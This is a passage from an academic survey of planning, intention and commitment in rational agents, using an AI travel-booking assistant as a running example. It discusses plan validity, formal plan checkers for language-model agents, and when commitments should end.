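A complete diagram of steps and links is an agent's plan only if the agent has certain beliefs and intentions about those steps. According to Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986), an agent has a plan to achieve an end by performing certain acts if it has three beliefs and three intentions. It believes that it can perform each act, that performing them all will achieve the end, and that each act plays a role in achieving it. It intends to perform each act, to perform them as a way of achieving the end, and for each to play its role. Her chapter in *Intentions in communication* (1990) is titled "Plans as complex mental attitudes", which sums up this view.

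An act can play a role in a plan in two ways. It can generate another act, which means that performing the first automatically performs the second, as clicking "confirm" generates buying a ticket. It can also enable one act to generate another by bringing about the necessary conditions, as logging in enables the click to buy the ticket. Pollack's formal version covers only generation, which is a serious restriction for a planning agent because most steps in the New York trip enable later ones.

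On this account, a plan can rest on a false belief and still be a plan. Pollack imagines that she wants to find out how her friend Kathy is, believes Kathy is in hospital, and plans to call her there. If Kathy has already gone home, the plan will fail, but it is still what Pollack intends to do. To understand the plan, an observer needs to know what Pollack believes, which a list of phone calls doesn't include.

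Pollack also distinguishes several ways a plan can be bad. In her main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file, and plans to do so by letting only faculty members read it. The plan is unexecutable if the computer has no such setting. It is ill-formed if the setting exists but won't keep Tom out, because he is the system manager. Pollack calls a request incoherent if the observer can't think of any belief that would connect the action to the goal, as when a user says that he wants to talk to Kathy and therefore needs to learn to stand on his head.

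She has the observer tell an ill-formed plan from an incoherent one by looking for an explanatory belief, namely that acts of one type generate acts of another type under certain conditions. The user may believe that restricting a file to a group keeps out everyone outside the group. This rule is wrong because it has no exception for system managers. Or the user may know the correct rule but not know that Tom is the system manager. Either mistake leads to the same plan and the same outcome.

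An agent that records these beliefs about its own plans can tell what to correct when a plan fails. For example, a user may be locked out of a hotel at midnight because the assistant was wrong about that hotel's hours, which affects one trip. But if the assistant assumed that all hotels let guests in at any hour, it should correct its library before it plans another trip.

The account has gaps as a specification for a planning agent. Pollack designed it to help a program answer questions about computer mail, and her demonstration system handled only a few key examples. She acknowledges that the definition leaves out commitment over time. It also fits finished plans better than partial ones. Three weeks ahead, for example, the assistant may be committed to the weekend before it has chosen any set of acts that it believes will get the user there.

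### Leaving things undecided

Plans can be partial in two ways. A temporally partial plan covers some periods and not others. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, an agent has planned a lecture, an errand, a meeting and picking up her child from school, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. A structurally partial plan settles an end but not the means, as when the agent decides to buy a book without choosing a route to the shop or which credit card to use.

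Earlier hierarchical planners, such as NOAH in the 1970s, also produced partial plans, but only as drafts of complete ones. Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent could act on a plan before it was complete. For example, the assistant can buy the theatre ticket today without having thought about trains.

Under the principle of least commitment, a planner adds a constraint only when the plan needs it. The causal-link planner follows this principle when it leaves the order of the three bookings open. A planner can also leave the choice of an object open, by writing "take train x" along with the requirement that x reach New York on Friday night. If the user then has to work until six, the assistant removes the earlier trains from the possible values of x, whereas it would have to change a plan that named the 17:05.

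Leaving choices open mainly saves backtracking for a planner searching for a solution, but an agent in a changing world also has to consider what happens while it waits. Boella's agent stops refining a plan once the delay would lose more value than the refinement would gain. To compare the two, it weights the top and bottom of the plan's range of value according to its attitude to uncertainty. With equal weights, the earlier range of 40 to 70 for going by rail averages 55. Comparing individual trains might narrow the range to 50 to 64, which averages 57, but if the delay lowers the value by 4, the result is 53. More thinking isn't worth the delay, so the agent stops at "go by rail", and its execution component picks at random from the trains that fit. Bratman's agent also leaves the train open, but does so in order to think about it later.

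An agent can write a branch into its plan for a contingency before it arises. Cariani gives the example of someone who plans a bike route in case the weekend is dry and a museum trip in case it rains. But the number of branches multiplies with each added contingency, as does the number of entries in a policy. Bratman and colleagues note that no agent can feasibly consider every possibility in advance, so designers added monitoring and replanning to many practical systems. But those designers still assumed that the world wouldn't change during replanning.

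As a rough test, an agent should prepare a branch if c < p(r + l), where c is the effort of preparing it now, p is the probability of needing it, r is the effort of replanning later, and l is the loss from options that will have disappeared by then. If the train has a 5% chance of being cancelled, c = 2, r = 4, and coach seats will still be available, then l = 0 and p(r + l) is only 0.2, so the assistant shouldn't prepare a branch. If the coach is likely to sell out as soon as the train is cancelled, and missing the weekend would be a loss of 200, p(r + l) rises to 10.2, and the assistant should reserve a refundable coach seat in advance. Most of a branch's value often comes from a step like this, which the agent has to take before it knows whether the branch will be needed.

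### Live goals and their deadlines

A partial plan also tells the agent what to work on next, and Cariani makes this precise. He represents each option as a set of preconditions and a set of consequences. A live goal is a precondition of something the agent intends that the agent is not yet certain will hold, assuming that it carries out its other intentions. In symbols, where B(φ) is the agent's degree of belief in φ and I is its set of intentions:

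live goals = {φ : B(φ) < 1, and φ is a precondition of some option in I}

A live option is any option that has a live goal among its consequences. When the assistant commits to the musical, "the user is in New York on Saturday night" becomes a live goal, and the train, the coach and the flight become live options. Once it commits to the train, it can take the user's arrival for granted. But the user needs a ticket to take the train, so "the user has a train ticket" becomes the live goal instead, until the assistant buys one.

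Read strictly, the definition requires certainty, and no sensible assistant is completely certain that a train will run. If it puts the probability at 97%, the user's arrival remains an open goal, and the assistant keeps looking for ways to get to New York after it has found one. A designer would probably replace certainty with a probability threshold, which could be lower for a dinner reservation than for the last train home.

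The definition also contains no deadline. Means-end coherence supplies one in principle, since the agent must settle the means by the time it needs them. This deadline is usually earlier than the time when the precondition has to be true. Suppose the user needs to be in New York by Saturday evening, but the last fare within budget goes off sale at midnight on Thursday. If comparing trains and paying takes the assistant an hour, it has to start by eleven on Thursday night. In general, the latest time to start is when the last acceptable option closes, minus the time needed to choose and secure it. The agent has to estimate when that option will close, and a cautious agent will leave a margin.

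### Three ways to get it wrong

Planning the far future in too much detail wastes effort and can create needless conflicts. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open. An agent that decided too early to pay for the book in cash might rule out the lunch.

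Leaving purposes out of a plan causes problems later. If the user switches to the Washington concert, an assistant that recorded only "book hotel, confirmed" can't tell that the hotel was for the musical. Reconstructing links from preconditions and effects, as *LOGIV* does, would show that the booking supplied a room, but not that the assistant paid an extra $80 for this one because it was near the theatre. The assistant can record a purpose in a few words when it makes the choice, but may be unable to recover it afterwards.

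An agent can also leave the choice of means open too long, even when each choice still looks easy. Suppose the user has $900 for the weekend, and the cheapest acceptable train, hotel and theatre ticket are $250, $450 and $180. The total is $880, so the agent sees no urgency and books nothing. A week later, every price has gone up by 10%. The user can still afford any two of them, but all three now cost $968.

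## Checking a plan before adopting it

An assistant that compares each booking separately with the $900 budget will approve all three at the new prices of $275, $495 and $198, even though they total $968. To catch this before it pays for anything, it has to check the plan as a whole. It should check that each step will be possible when its turn comes, that the steps lead to the goal, and that the plan is consistent with its beliefs and its other plans.

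### Valid plans

Planning research defines steps and goals exactly, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to test language-model agents. A planning task is a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from doing a in s, and has no value if a is impossible there. An action a is applicable in s if γ(s, a) has a value.

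A plan ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩ is executable if each action aₜ is applicable in the state sₜ₋₁ that the earlier actions lead to, where sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). It is valid if it is executable and its final state s_T is in G.

Suppose the goal is for the user to have a theatre ticket and a train ticket and no longer belong to the theatre club. At the start, the membership is active and the train has free seats. The assistant can check a three-step plan by hand:

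| Step | Precondition | Does it hold? | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the theatre ticket in the members' sale | The membership is active | Yes, from the start | The user has a theatre ticket |
| Cancel the membership | The membership is active | Yes, still | The membership is no longer active |
| Buy the train ticket | The train has free seats | Yes, from the start | The user has a train ticket |

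The final state meets all three parts of the goal, so the plan is valid. If the assistant cancelled the membership first, the check would fail at the second step. If it left out the train ticket, every step would be possible but the plan would not meet the goal, so the plan would be executable but not valid.

Checking a plan takes much less work than finding one. A twenty-step plan needs twenty applicability tests and a goal test, but if ten actions are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences to search.

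The check is reliable only if the description of the world it uses is accurate. If the train sold out an hour ago and the assistant hasn't noticed, the plan still passes. If the assistant knows the train is sold out, the plan conflicts with its beliefs, so the assistant should update the starting state and check again.

### The compatibility filter

The larger the share of options that the compatibility filter of the 1988 architecture blocks, the more computation it can use and still save work overall. Suppose filtering an option takes f units of computation, deliberating about it takes d, and the filter blocks a share q of all options. Filtering first saves work only if f < q × d. With 100 options, d = 10 and q = 0.7, a filter with f = 1 reduces the total from 1,000 units to 400, while a filter with f = 8 raises it to 1,100.

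A complete consistency test would often be too slow. Even in simple propositional logic, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Bratman and colleagues suggest a quicker check on times. For an important class of cases, this check could use an algorithm that combines constraints on time intervals and runs in polynomial time in the number of intervals.

Suppose the assistant finds a brewery tour in Brooklyn that ends at 19:15 on Saturday. The journey to the theatre takes 50 minutes, and the user has to be seated by 20:00. The user couldn't arrive before 20:05, so the filter blocks the tour. A filter that only checked for overlapping events would let the tour through, which makes it leaky. One that treated all of Saturday evening as taken would be clogged, because it would also block an early dinner next door to the theatre.

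A filter that lets through options that conflict with the agent's existing plans wastes some deliberation, but the agent may still notice the conflict while deliberating. If the filter blocks a good option, the agent never considers it unless the filter override lets it through. Letting too much through is therefore usually the safer fault, provided the agent doesn't assume during deliberation that the filter has caught every conflict.

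Two events can conflict without overlapping in time. In the earlier example, lunch would use up the cash for a book, so the filter has to track cash as well as time. Once the means-end reasoner suggests paying for the book in cash, the filter can block that suggestion and leave the credit card as an option. The filter therefore needs to check a partial plan again each time the agent fills in a detail.

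### Interference between plans

An agent with several unfinished plans can't compare their exact steps because it hasn't chosen all the steps yet. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, describes a method by Thangarajah and colleagues that compares summaries instead. Each summary covers a goal-plan tree and records a resource or effect as necessary if every way of achieving the goal involves it, and as possible if only some ways do.

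Before the prices rose, the hotel and the theatre ticket came to $630, and the user could travel by train for $250 or by coach for $90. The weekend would therefore cost between $720 and $880. Now the user also wants a birthday present for her sister, costing between $100 and $250, out of the same $900. Together the plans would cost between $820 and $1,130. This is a possible conflict, so the assistant can adopt both plans if it books the coach and spends no more than $180 on the present. If the cheapest suitable present were $200, the minimum would be $920, and the conflict would be necessary because no choice of transport could resolve it.

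Plans can also undo each other's effects. Thangarajah and colleagues call an effect preparatory if a later step depends on it, the relation that a causal link records. Suppose the user can collect her train ticket only with the card that paid for it, and another of the assistant's plans is to replace that card. The assistant can avoid the conflict by scheduling the replacement for after the trip, but not if someone has stolen the card and the bank must cancel it today.

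The agent can compile these summaries in advance and update them as it acts. It can also use them to find shared subgoals, such as one visit to the bank that serves two plans. But a summary loses information about which requirements belong to the same option. If the coach is the cheapest way to travel and the train is the fastest, the summary may list the coach's price and the train's journey time as minimums. A user with just enough money for the coach and just enough time for the train would meet both minimums, even though the coach is too slow for her and the train is too expensive.

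GROVE avoids this by evaluating whole executions. It combines the possible step sequences of different plans, discards combinations that can't be carried out, and ranks the rest by preference. Two fixed seven-step sequences can interleave in 3,432 ways, and three in about 399 million, so Leask also gives a bounded version that evaluates only a sample of the combinations.

### Intentions as database entries

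Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009 that an agent should treat its intentions as entries in a database. A planner or other reasoner decides what to do, and the database stores the decisions alongside the agent's beliefs and keeps them all consistent with one another. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea in a logic. It introduces the consistency problem with Bobby, a household robot that has agreed to buy ingredients at 14:00. At noon Bobby also accepts a three-hour cleaning job. The two commitments conflict from that moment, and Bobby never gets to the shop.

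In their logic, an intention is a pair (a, t), an action and the time to do it. Strong beliefs are those that hold regardless of what the agent intends, including beliefs about which sequences of actions are possible. Weak beliefs also include whatever follows from the intentions:

WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

Here SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions, and Cn adds all logical consequences. The assistant has a strong belief that coaches run on Fridays and a weak belief that the user will be in New York on Friday night. It has to give up the weak belief if it drops the coach from its plan and has no other transport.

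van Zee and colleagues treat preconditions and effects differently. An agent that intends an action weakly believes that the effects will follow. It doesn't have to believe that the preconditions will hold, but it mustn't believe that they won't. The assistant can therefore intend the user to see the musical before it has thought about trains, and can go on to plan a late supper after the show.

Each intention might pass this test while the set fails. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) gives the example of a researcher who can afford a workshop or the conference after it, but not both. If she checks the preconditions one intention at a time, she finds enough money for each. The logic therefore needs preconditions for sequences of actions, so that paying for the workshop counts against the conference. For intentions at times t₁ < … < tₙ, van Zee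 and colleagues define:

Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ pre(aₜ₁, aₜ₁₊₁, …, aₜₙ)ₜ₁

The sequence in brackets has the intended action at every time that has one. The symbol ⋁ means "or" and covers every way of filling the remaining times with other actions. The symbol ◇₀ means "it is possible, as of time 0, that". The database is coherent if the strong beliefs don't imply that Cohere(I) is false, which means the agent must not believe that it is impossible to carry out all its intentions together.

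This is stricter than requiring the weak beliefs to be consistent. In the logic, a true precondition guarantees that an action is possible, but an action can be possible even when its precondition is false. The database could therefore record two purchases and remain consistent even if no course of events satisfies the preconditions of both.

Coherence also allows plans that depend on unacceptable actions. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, but can't afford both. The intentions are still coherent if Bobby could rob a bank at time 1. If robbery is the only way to carry out both, the database may even imply that Bobby will do it. Likewise, the $968 weekend is coherent if the assistant is able to take $68 from the user's rent account. A designer has to rule out such actions separately, because the coherence condition only tests whether the intentions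 are possible together.

Coherence also does not require the agent to have chosen any means, so it is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence. The logic assumes that the effects of actions are certain, so it cannot represent a payment page that fails half the time.

### Whether intending requires expecting success

In this logic, an agent weakly believes that everything it intends will succeed. Bratman requires only that the agent's beliefs be consistent with that success, as in the case of the absent-minded cyclist. Chapter 8 of his 1987 book contains a case that casts doubt on even this weaker condition.

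A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that hitting either target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both targets at the same moment, both games shut down. He knows this, and shoots at both targets because that gives him a better chance of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, in just the way he was trying to.

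The player seems to have hit the first target intentionally. If doing something intentionally requires intending to do it, then he intended to hit that target. He must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying to hit it in exactly the same way. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs, even though he was playing sensibly. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither. A person can do something intentionally because they were trying to do it, without having intended that particular result.

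The case doesn't settle the disagreement between Bratman and those who think intending requires expecting success. They can also say that the player intended neither hit, since he expected neither. It is a problem for anyone who thinks people intend whatever they are trying to achieve. Hugh McCann accepted that view and replied that the player reasonably intends both hits, so the demand for consistency must have exceptions. Carlos Núñez also challenged the rule against intentions that are inconsistent with one's beliefs, and Bratman calls that challenge forceful in the notes to *Rational Planning Agency* (2017).

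A software agent can easily end up in the player's position. Suppose an assistant is trying to book a hotel room for a weekend, and two hotels have waiting lists. Each list offers a 30% chance of a room, and the company that owns both hotels never gives one guest both rooms. Applying to both raises the chance to 60%. If the assistant records "get a room at the first hotel" as an intention, its filter will block the second application. It would do better to intend to get a room at either hotel and record the two applications as attempts. It also shouldn't plan the rest of the weekend around getting a room at a particular hotel.

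Having many plans raises a similar problem, which Sam Shpall calls the calendar paradox. If an agent has fifty independent intentions, each with a 98% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The agent should expect at least one to fail, even though nothing is wrong with any of them. Bratman allows exceptions for such cases. A designer can avoid the problem by having the agent test whether its plans could all succeed, as the coherence condition does, rather than whether it expects them all to succeed.

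### Why consistency and coherence matter at all

Someone who intends to see a musical in New York and hear a singer in Washington on the same Saturday night has made a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what it is. Niko Kolodny argues that the problem lies in her reasons for each evening. If the musical is the better choice, she already has reason to drop the concert, and a separate rule of consistency adds nothing. If the evenings are equally good, she still has reason not to pay for a ticket she can't use. He compares caring about consistency for its own sake to a concern with "psychic tidiness". Joseph Raz raises a similar doubt about means-end coherence. He argues that her reason to take the means comes from the value of the end, so intending an end that isn't worth pursuing doesn't give her one.

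Bratman originally argued that plans should be consistent and coherent because people who keep them that way do better in the long run. But a habit can be useful in general without giving anyone a reason to follow it when breaking it would do no harm. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he accepts that usefulness doesn't fully explain why these norms have force in a particular case, and adds an argument from self-governance. Someone governs her own life when her plans settle where she stands on practical questions and guide what she does. If she intends two incompatible things for Saturday night, her plans don't settle where she stands on that night. The inconsistency therefore directly undermines her self-governance, even if it does no other harm.

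Bratman argues that an agent with the capacity to plan and to govern itself over time is under rational pressure to make that self-governance one of its ends. He adds in his notes that this isn't an argument for acquiring a new basic capacity. So the argument gives a designer no reason to build a self-governing assistant, and it doesn't apply to an assistant that lacks the capacity.

A designer doesn't need it, because long-run usefulness is a good reason to choose a general policy. Kolodny's argument still matters for how an agent should resolve a conflict. If the musical clashes with an emergency work call, cancelling either would restore consistency, but the assistant should keep the one the user has more reason to care about.

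### External plan checkers for language models

A language model can write a plausible plan that isn't valid, so researchers often pair the model with a separate checking program. They commonly use VAL, which checks plans written in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. A checker is sound if it never approves an invalid plan.

A sound checker helps even if it doesn't explain what is wrong with a plan. If a model produces a valid plan 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid plan in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the checker can identify it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning problems in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). A sound checker improved results substantially, and repeating the original prompt until an answer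 passed kept most of the gain. When GPT-4 criticized its own answers instead, performance fell in almost all of the domains, partly because it rejected many correct answers.

Models have since become much better planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems from eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. These results overturn the older finding that language models can't plan reliably even in simple domains. Plans still need checking, because Gemini failed on 115 problems and nothing in the way a language model works guarantees a valid plan.

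How much formal tools add now depends heavily on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a PDDL-based system on four sets of problems. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three sets and over 90% in the fourth, far more than GPT-5.4 solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system.

At the other extreme, a model may be too weak to use the feedback. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), a formal checker intervenes while the model is still reasoning. This raised R1-14B's success rate from 46% to 96%, but a Phi model's rose only from 6% to 19%, and it generated more than twice as much text. Some models repeated the same mistake, such as moving a block before clearing the one on top of it. The calculation above assumed independent attempts, but a model that keeps making the same mistake gains little from another try.

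The problem also has to be in a form that the checker can read. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates each plan into a formal model, which a conventional program then checks. Even if the program is sound, it checks the translation, which may differ from the plan.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) applies formal checking to agents that use software tools, for example to handle airline bookings. A language model writes a plan with branches. Before the agent calls any tool, a verifier checks that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's rules. In one example, the plan is to look up a reservation, confirm that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The verifier rejects this plan because the rules also require the agent to check that the customer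 hasn't already flown.

The full system also checks each call during execution and blocks any that would break a rule. It had no violations across 207 tasks and four models, but the gains in completed tasks are stronger evidence. The system blocks violations of the same formal rules that the researchers used to count them, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. With the system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative.

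Most of this gain came from checks during execution rather than from checking the plan in advance. When He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the airline tasks, verifying the plan raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate only from 44% to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. Building plans from verified parts raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding checks during execution raised them to 60% and 62%. Without those checks, the language model carrying out the plan could depart from what the verifier had approved.

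## Stating when a commitment ends

The theatre's payment page fails half the time. If the assistant dropped an intention whenever a step failed, it would give up on the musical in half of all cases, although five independent attempts would get a ticket about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If it kept every intention until it succeeded, it would keep submitting the payment form even after the theatre cancelled the show. To avoid both mistakes, the assistant must know which events end a commitment and which are only setbacks.

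Leask illustrates the difference with a Mars rover that gathers rocks and drops them into a collection bin. One rock turns out to be the tip of an enormous boulder, so the rover should give up on it. Another falls into the bin by accident when the rover's wheels slip, so the rover should stop trying to deposit it. A third falls on the ground. The first attempt to deposit it has failed, but the rover should pick it up and try again if it can.

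### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, describe commitment by stating when an agent can drop a goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis on their theory, sets out their definition of a persistent goal. An agent x has a persistent goal that p if:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

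BEL stands for what the agent x believes and GOAL for what x has chosen to pursue. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever becomes true, A becomes true first. So the agent believes that p isn't true yet, wants it to be true later, and keeps wanting this until it believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

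Either belief also forces the agent to stop, because in this theory an agent's goals have to fit its beliefs. It can't pursue something it believes will never happen or has already happened.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, describe this kind of commitment as fanatical. They give a slightly different definition that adds q, a reason for keeping the goal:

PGOAL(x, p, q) ≡ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

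Here ◇p means that p is true now or later, and UNTIL(A, B) means that B stays true until A becomes true. The agent can now end its commitment in a third case, when it believes that q is false.

Let p be "the user sees the musical on Saturday night". If the theatre cancels that performance, the commitment ends under both definitions. If p were just "the user sees the musical", the commitment would continue under both for as long as the assistant thought the show might return. Now suppose the performance is still going ahead, but the user no longer wants to see the musical. A fanatical assistant has to carry on, because p is neither true nor impossible. If q is "the user wants to see the musical", the second definition lets the assistant stop.

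The UNTIL clause guarantees only that the goal lasts at least until the assistant believes q is false, so the assistant could go on pursuing p after that. A designer therefore has to add a rule that the assistant drops any goal whose reason no longer holds.

One goal can be the reason for another. The assistant may want the user to have a train ticket because it wants her in New York, and want her in New York because of the musical. If it drops the musical, the other two goals lose their reasons. But if she is also meeting a friend in Brooklyn on Sunday, the journey has a second reason, and q should mention both. Levesque and colleagues note that q can also include an expiry date. They would prefer to give the agent a changing set of priorities, so that it could drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

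They then define an intention to do an action a as a particular kind of persistent goal:

INTEND(x, a, q) ≡ PGOAL(x, DONE(x, [UNTIL(DONE(x, a), BEL(x, DOING(x, a)))]?; a), q)

The part in square brackets requires that, when a begins, x will believe it is doing a until it has done it, so x commits itself to doing a knowingly. Suppose the assistant intends to buy a theatre ticket but buys one accidentally by clicking the wrong button while comparing seats. It hasn't carried out its intention, because it didn't know what it was doing. But it formed the intention to get the user a ticket, so once it notices that she has one, it can drop the intention, as the rover can with the rock that fell into the bin.

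### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic state alongside beliefs and goals, and add separate rules for how long intentions last. They represent the future as a tree whose branches are the different ways events could go. "Inevitable" means on every branch, and "optional" means on at least one. Their three rules differ only in what follows U, which stands for "until":

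Blind: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ))

Single-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))

Open-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent can also stop when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent can stop when it no longer has the goal. For the musical, the rules work out as follows:

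| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant believes the user has seen the musical | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| The assistant learns that the theatre has cancelled the show | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| The user loses interest, so the musical is no longer a goal | Continues | Continues | Ends |
| The payment page fails once | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The open-minded assistant stops when the theatre cancels because, under another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent must believe that its goals are achievable. An agent's intentions must be among its goals, so it must believe that they are achievable too. A blindly committed assistant keeps its intention until it believes that the user has seen the show, so, oddly, it can't believe before then that the theatre has cancelled the show. A real program could record the cancellation and keep trying,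 but it would be violating the axioms.

According to Rao and Georgeff, if an agent's beliefs are true, fanatical commitment corresponds to single-minded commitment, and commitment relative to a reason corresponds to open-minded commitment. The match isn't exact. Suppose a newspaper reports that the show may close before Saturday, and the assistant can't tell whether it will. Cohen and Levesque's agent carries on because it doesn't believe that the show will close, but the single-minded agent can stop because it no longer believes that the user can see the show. An assistant that reads a lot of rumours would do better with Cohen and Levesque's rule, or could ask the theatre before applying the single-minded rule.

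Under open-minded commitment, an intention ends when its goal does, but another process has to decide when that happens. A stored reason at least gives that process something definite to check.

Rao and Georgeff suggest that an agent could be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. The assistant could then give up the musical, but wouldn't reconsider the train once chosen. Taken literally, this means it would still try to buy the train ticket after giving up the musical, as long as tickets were available. Singh (1991) argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. The assistant can follow both suggestions if it stores the weekend as the reason for the train. It will then ignore coaches unless the weekend is cancelled, in which case it will drop the train too.

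### Side effects

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. If the anaesthetic prevents it, she won't try to cause it some other way. A definition of intention therefore shouldn't turn every expected consequence into a further commitment.

Cohen and Levesque's definition avoids this in many cases, though Creel notes that they admit it isn't perfect. In their logic, an agent's goals include whatever it believes will follow from them, so the pain counts as a goal. But if the patient reads about a new anaesthetic and stops expecting pain, pain stops being one of her goals, even though she hasn't felt any and still could, so it was never a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff object that this depends on her changing her mind. If she expects pain right up to the filling, she keeps the pain as a goal for as long as the filling, and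 it meets the definition of a persistent goal.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, something is a goal only if it is true in all of the agent's "goal worlds". Every world that the patient believes possible has to contain a goal world, but there can be extra goal worlds that she doesn't believe possible. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. Because she feels no pain in that world, pain isn't one of her goals. She can still act on her belief that the filling will hurt, for example by bringing a strong painkiller.

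This blocks the unwanted conclusion but doesn't show which consequences an agent intends. A designer can identify those from a record of each step's purpose. The assistant knows that the weekend will cost hundreds of dollars and leave the user tired on Monday, but neither is the purpose of any step, so if the hotel waives its fee, the assistant shouldn't look for something else to spend the money on.

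### Commitments that nobody acts on

An agent can have a persistent goal without doing anything about it. The assistant could put off buying the ticket every day and still meet the definition. Cohen and Levesque tried to rule this out by assuming that agents eventually drop every goal, but this assumption is too strong. If an agent never comes to believe that p is impossible, it can drop the goal p only by believing that p is true. If its beliefs about p are also always correct, p must eventually come true.

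Creel quotes a counterexample that Singh published in 1992. In it, Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never concludes that Kohl won't get there, and is never wrong about whether Kohl has. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man tries to make that happen.

Rao and Georgeff's system has a similar problem. It assumes that an agent eventually gives up each of its intentions, and a blindly committed agent can do this only by believing that it has succeeded. They prove that it will come to believe this, but acknowledge that the proof works whether or not the agent ever acts on its intention. They therefore prove a more demanding result for single-minded agents that do only what they intend and still believe, after each action, that they can succeed. They expect an agent to keep this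 belief in a world without surprises, but surprises can happen when the assistant buys tickets.

In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a paper with the same title as the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger repair the original theory with a different assumption. Unless the agent comes to believe that its goal is impossible, it must at some point have a sequence of actions that it believes it is about to carry out and that will achieve the goal. If that belief is right, the agent's actions achieve the goal. That point could still come after Saturday, so the assistant also needs a date in the goal and a latest time to start.

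Singh found two further problems with the original definition. First, an agent can't intend to repeat an action immediately, because it can't have a persistent goal of having done what it believes it has just done. If the payment page fails just after the assistant submits the form, the assistant can't intend to submit it again straight away. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an expected outcome to each intended action. The assistant can then intend to resubmit the form so that the user has a ticket, because she doesn't have one yet. Second, an agent can't hold several intentions at once unless it knows in advance how their steps will fit together. Creel and colleagues add a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a complete plan, which brings the theory closer to Bratman's partial plans.

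### Commitments that are too hard to drop

In his 1991 paper, Singh complains that persistent goals last too long. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars so that history books will mention him as a pioneer of interplanetary travel. He then realizes that he doesn't want to do the training. Neither version of the definition lets him drop the goal, because going to Mars is still possible and he would still like to be in the history books. The assistant couldn't drop its goal either if the only remaining theatre tickets cost $2,000 and the user still wanted to see the show.

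Singh objects to the obvious remedy of letting agents drop goals that have come to take too many resources. He argues that it leads to the rule "keep an intention as long as it is useful", which he considers true but empty. The rule also requires the agent to judge the usefulness of each intention at every moment, which intentions were meant to avoid.

His own proposal gives each intention a level of commitment, which measures how much effort the agent will put into it. He writes this as Commits(x, p, c), where x is the agent and c is the level, and x intends p if c is greater than zero. The agent sets c to the value it expects from the intention. It doesn't have to reconsider until it has put in well over that much effort or run out of low-effort, low-risk methods. Someone who has to be at the airport by six might try several times to hail a taxi, then rent a car or ask a friend for a lift,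 but shouldn't hijack a bus.

This works well for an assistant, because a program can easily track the money and time it has used. But Singh also allows the agent to renew its commitment at a new level when it reaches the limit. If the assistant allows itself another $200 every time it spends $200 trying to get a ticket, there is no limit on its total spending. The designer should cap the total as well.

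### Whether persistence is part of intention

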